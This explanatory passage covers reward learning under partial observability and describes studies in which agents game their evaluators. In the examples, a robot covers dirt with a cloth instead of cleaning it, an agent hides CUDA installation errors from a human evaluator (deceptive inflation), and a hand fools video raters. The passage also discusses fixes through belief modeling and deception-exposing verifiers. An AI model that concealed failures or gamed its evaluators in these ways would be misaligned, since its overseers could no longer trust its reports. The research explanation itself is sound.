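Ghosh and colleagues trained LEEP on 200 levels of each of four video games and tested it on new ones. It did better than ordinary PPO in three games and about equally well in the fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO got worse at new mazes as training went on and ended up below its random starting policy. LEEP avoided this decline. But its combined policy has no memory, so it can hedge by acting at random but can't rule out possibilities. Ghosh and colleagues also acknowledge that four policies are a crude sample of the worlds that fit the training data. The tests measured success on new levels, so they don't show whether LEEP would choose an intended goal over a proxy.

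### When the reward cannot tell two states apart

So far the reward itself has been correct. But a person or program has to compute it, often from a camera image or a written log. If a reward function r takes only a single observation, and states s and s′ both produce the observation o, then both states earn r(o), and no choice of r can rank one above the other.

For example, suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 when the camera shows a clean table. It can wipe the table, which subtracts 3, or cover the dirt with a white cloth that looks like the tabletop, which subtracts 1. Wiping leaves it with 7 and covering with 9, so it learns to cover the dirt. This can happen even if the robot correctly detects that the table is dirty, because the reward function doesn't distinguish a clean table from a covered one. Giving the robot more memory or better sensors would only help it find the cloth.

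A reward based on a sequence of images could distinguish the two states if the camera recorded the robot spreading the cloth. A noisy sensor may also distinguish them on average if the covered table sometimes looks slightly different. But if the two states always produce the same sequence of observations, a longer recording doesn't help.

Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch posed the general problem in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) under the name "environmental goals". They asked how to build a system that pursues a goal defined by the state of its environment instead of by its sensory data. An agent can always check whether it has met a goal defined by its observations, but it may meet that goal by using a cloth to block its view. Blocking the view wouldn't meet a goal defined by the state of the world, but then neither the agent nor whoever rewards it may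 know when it has succeeded.

### Hidden error messages

Many language models learn from people's judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators compare pairs of runs and say which they prefer, a program infers a reward from their choices, and the model trains to maximize it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where the agent sees the full state but the evaluator sees only part of it.

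In the usual model of RLHF, the evaluator prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂))),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs and β says how consistent the evaluator is. With β at 1, a run that is better by 1 wins about 73 percent of comparisons. We can work backwards from such percentages to the differences in return, so enough comparisons determine every return up to a constant that doesn't affect the best policy.

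Lang and colleagues replace the true returns with the returns the evaluator expects. The evaluator sees a sequence of observations, forms a belief about which sequences of states might have produced it, and averages the returns of those sequences. A standard learning algorithm that assumes the evaluator saw everything will learn this average, called the apparent return, and the agent will then maximize how good its runs look to the evaluator.

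In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1. Installing CUDA as well is worth 11, and a failed attempt is worth −4. The agent can also hide error messages by having the computer discard them. A hidden failure is worth −4 − r, where the penalty r reflects how much the evaluator would dislike the concealment.

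The evaluator sees only a log. The log shows only that the drivers were installed, both after a hidden failure and when the agent stops at that point. Let h be the probability that the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when it sees such a log. Both runs then have an apparent return of 1 − h(5 + r). The table gives the average returns for r = 1, calculated from the example's formulas, for two combinations of h and the probability that CUDA installs correctly.

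| After installing the drivers | True return (chance 50%) | Apparent return (h = 0.5) | True return (chance 10%) | Apparent return (h = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation works half the time, the agent should try it and show any errors. But it learns to hide them, because hiding looks better to an evaluator who half believes that the agent simply stopped. With these numbers, hiding looks best until h exceeds 5/6. In general the threshold is 5/(5 + r), so a heavier penalty for concealment lets a less suspicious evaluator prevent it.

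An evaluator can also be too suspicious. When the installation works only one time in ten, the agent should stop after the drivers. But a very suspicious evaluator takes the short log as a sign of a hidden failure and rates stopping below an open failure. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing.

Lang and colleagues named these two effects deceptive inflation and overjustification. A policy shows deceptive inflation if the evaluator overestimates its return more, on average, than the best policy's, and its apparent return is higher. It shows overjustification if the evaluator underestimates its return less, on average, than the best policy's, but its true return is lower. Their everyday example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time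 to discuss what to do next.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if observations are a fixed function of the state, RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then evaluators must overestimate the selected policy's return more than the best policy's, underestimate it less, or both. A policy's apparent return equals its true return plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The selected policy has a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return, so its overestimate minus its underestimate must be larger.

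Neither definition requires intent. The agent doesn't have to represent what the evaluator believes, because training only has to reward runs that look better to the evaluator. The result is therefore broader than one about deliberate lying, but "deceptive" here also covers behaviour that many people wouldn't call a lie.

An evaluator can also be too trusting. In another example, installing a package called NumPy normally leaves no message if it succeeds, so a success looks the same as not trying. Compared with not trying, a success is worth 5 and a failure −1, and each is equally likely, so a quiet attempt is worth 2 on average. If the evaluator is 90 percent sure that silence means success, not trying seems worth 4.5, and the agent learns to do nothing. If the evaluator is only 10 percent sure, not trying seems worth 0.5 and a quiet attempt −0.25. The agent then learns to print a long report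 of its success, even if having to read it makes a success worth 1 less to the evaluator and lowers the true average to 1.5.

Lang and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations with an artificial evaluator. The agents' switch from hiding errors to showing them happened exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy example, the agents matched the predictions with four exceptions.

The evaluator's beliefs matter because they don't keep up with changes in the agent's behavior. If the evaluator knew that the agent always hid its errors, it would know that a missing message meant a failure. Then h would be 1, and the apparent value of hiding errors would equal its true value, 3. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true average returns are equal whenever the evaluator knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly, but they call this case unrealistic.

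These examples are small enough to solve by hand, and real evaluators don't compute expected returns, but experiments with more complex systems support the same conclusion. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 test in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. The paper also cites language models that misled people who had too little time or skill to check answers and programs.

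### What remains ambiguous if we model the evaluator

If the program were given the evaluator's beliefs after each log, it could interpret the comparisons correctly by searching for returns that, averaged over those beliefs, would produce the evaluator's choices. This can resolve the ambiguity in some cases, but others stay ambiguous with any amount of data.

A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had set errors to be hidden, and both runs are worth 11. Suppose the evaluator considers them equally likely. If we changed their values to 111 with hiding and −89 without, the average would still be 11 and the evaluator would make the same choices, so its comparisons could not reveal the mistake. A program that learned the changed values would teach the agent to hide errors.

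Lang and colleagues describe all such changes with a matrix B, which turns the true return of each sequence of states into the return that the evaluator expects from each sequence of observations. A change in returns has no effect on the comparisons if B turns it into zero. Many of these changes are ruled out, however, because the change must also come from assigning rewards to individual states. They call the remaining changes the ambiguity. If only the zero change remains, the comparisons determine every return up to a constant.

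In the NumPy example, the evaluator can't distinguish a quiet success from an early stop. The ambiguity still disappears, because the states in the run that stops early also occur in runs that the evaluator can identify. Those runs determine the value of stopping, and the value of a quiet success follows from it.

Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that was given the evaluator's beliefs, using four settings of the two examples. The standard version never found the best policy, and the second version found it in three settings. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback was still ambiguous in that setting. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns.

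Lang and Forré describe an evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball", because a real evaluator doesn't hold a probability for every sequence of states that could have produced a log with thousands of lines. In their model, the return of a run is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the evaluator values it. The evaluator scores a video with the same sum, using the features that the evaluator believes are present.

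Suppose the two features are "near the ball" and "grasped". An evaluator gives a score of 10 if they believe the hand is near the ball and has grasped it, and 2 if they believe it is only near. From these scores, the program can infer that being near adds 2 points and grasping adds 8. If the evaluator wrongly believed that the hand had grasped the ball, a program with that information can give the run its true return of 2 instead of 10.

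If evaluators always believed either that both features were present or that neither was, the program would learn that the two together are worth 10 but not how to divide the value between them. Lang and Forré call a model of beliefs complete when no such ambiguity remains. It is enough that every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that evaluators believe in after some observation. Which videos evaluators see therefore matters as much as how many judgements they make. Similarly, the mouse needed some mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

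The program also requires a list of the features evaluators care about, and nobody has one. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace the exact one if it is complete and can represent everything the true model can. They suggest building the broader model from the internal representations of large neural networks. Their work is theoretical and this proposal is preliminary, and they report no test of it on real evaluators.

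### Giving the evaluator a better view

The more direct remedy is to show the evaluator what the agent did. In the CUDA example, an evaluator with a log of every command would see that the agent had redirected its errors, so the agent would no longer gain by hiding them. Full records take time to read, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgements based on complete information with many based on partial information. Evaluators could also question the agent about what they didn't see, but nobody yet knows how to ensure that its answers reflect what it knows.

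A complete record doesn't help an evaluator who can't interpret it. Lang and Forré give the example of an evaluator who has every line of a mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is correct, so a valid proof and a flawed one look equally good. Aliasing can therefore arise from how an evaluator processes information as well as from what the evaluator sees, just as it can in an agent.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, give part of this work to a second model. It reads the agent's full record and earns a reward for exposing deception, while a separate verifier checks the second model's claims and penalizes the agent for those it confirms. They prove that honesty is then the agent's best strategy if the penalty is larger than what the agent would gain by deceiving and the verifier's errors are less than half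 the score difference between a correct report and a wrong one. Larger errors could make a false report score higher than a true one.
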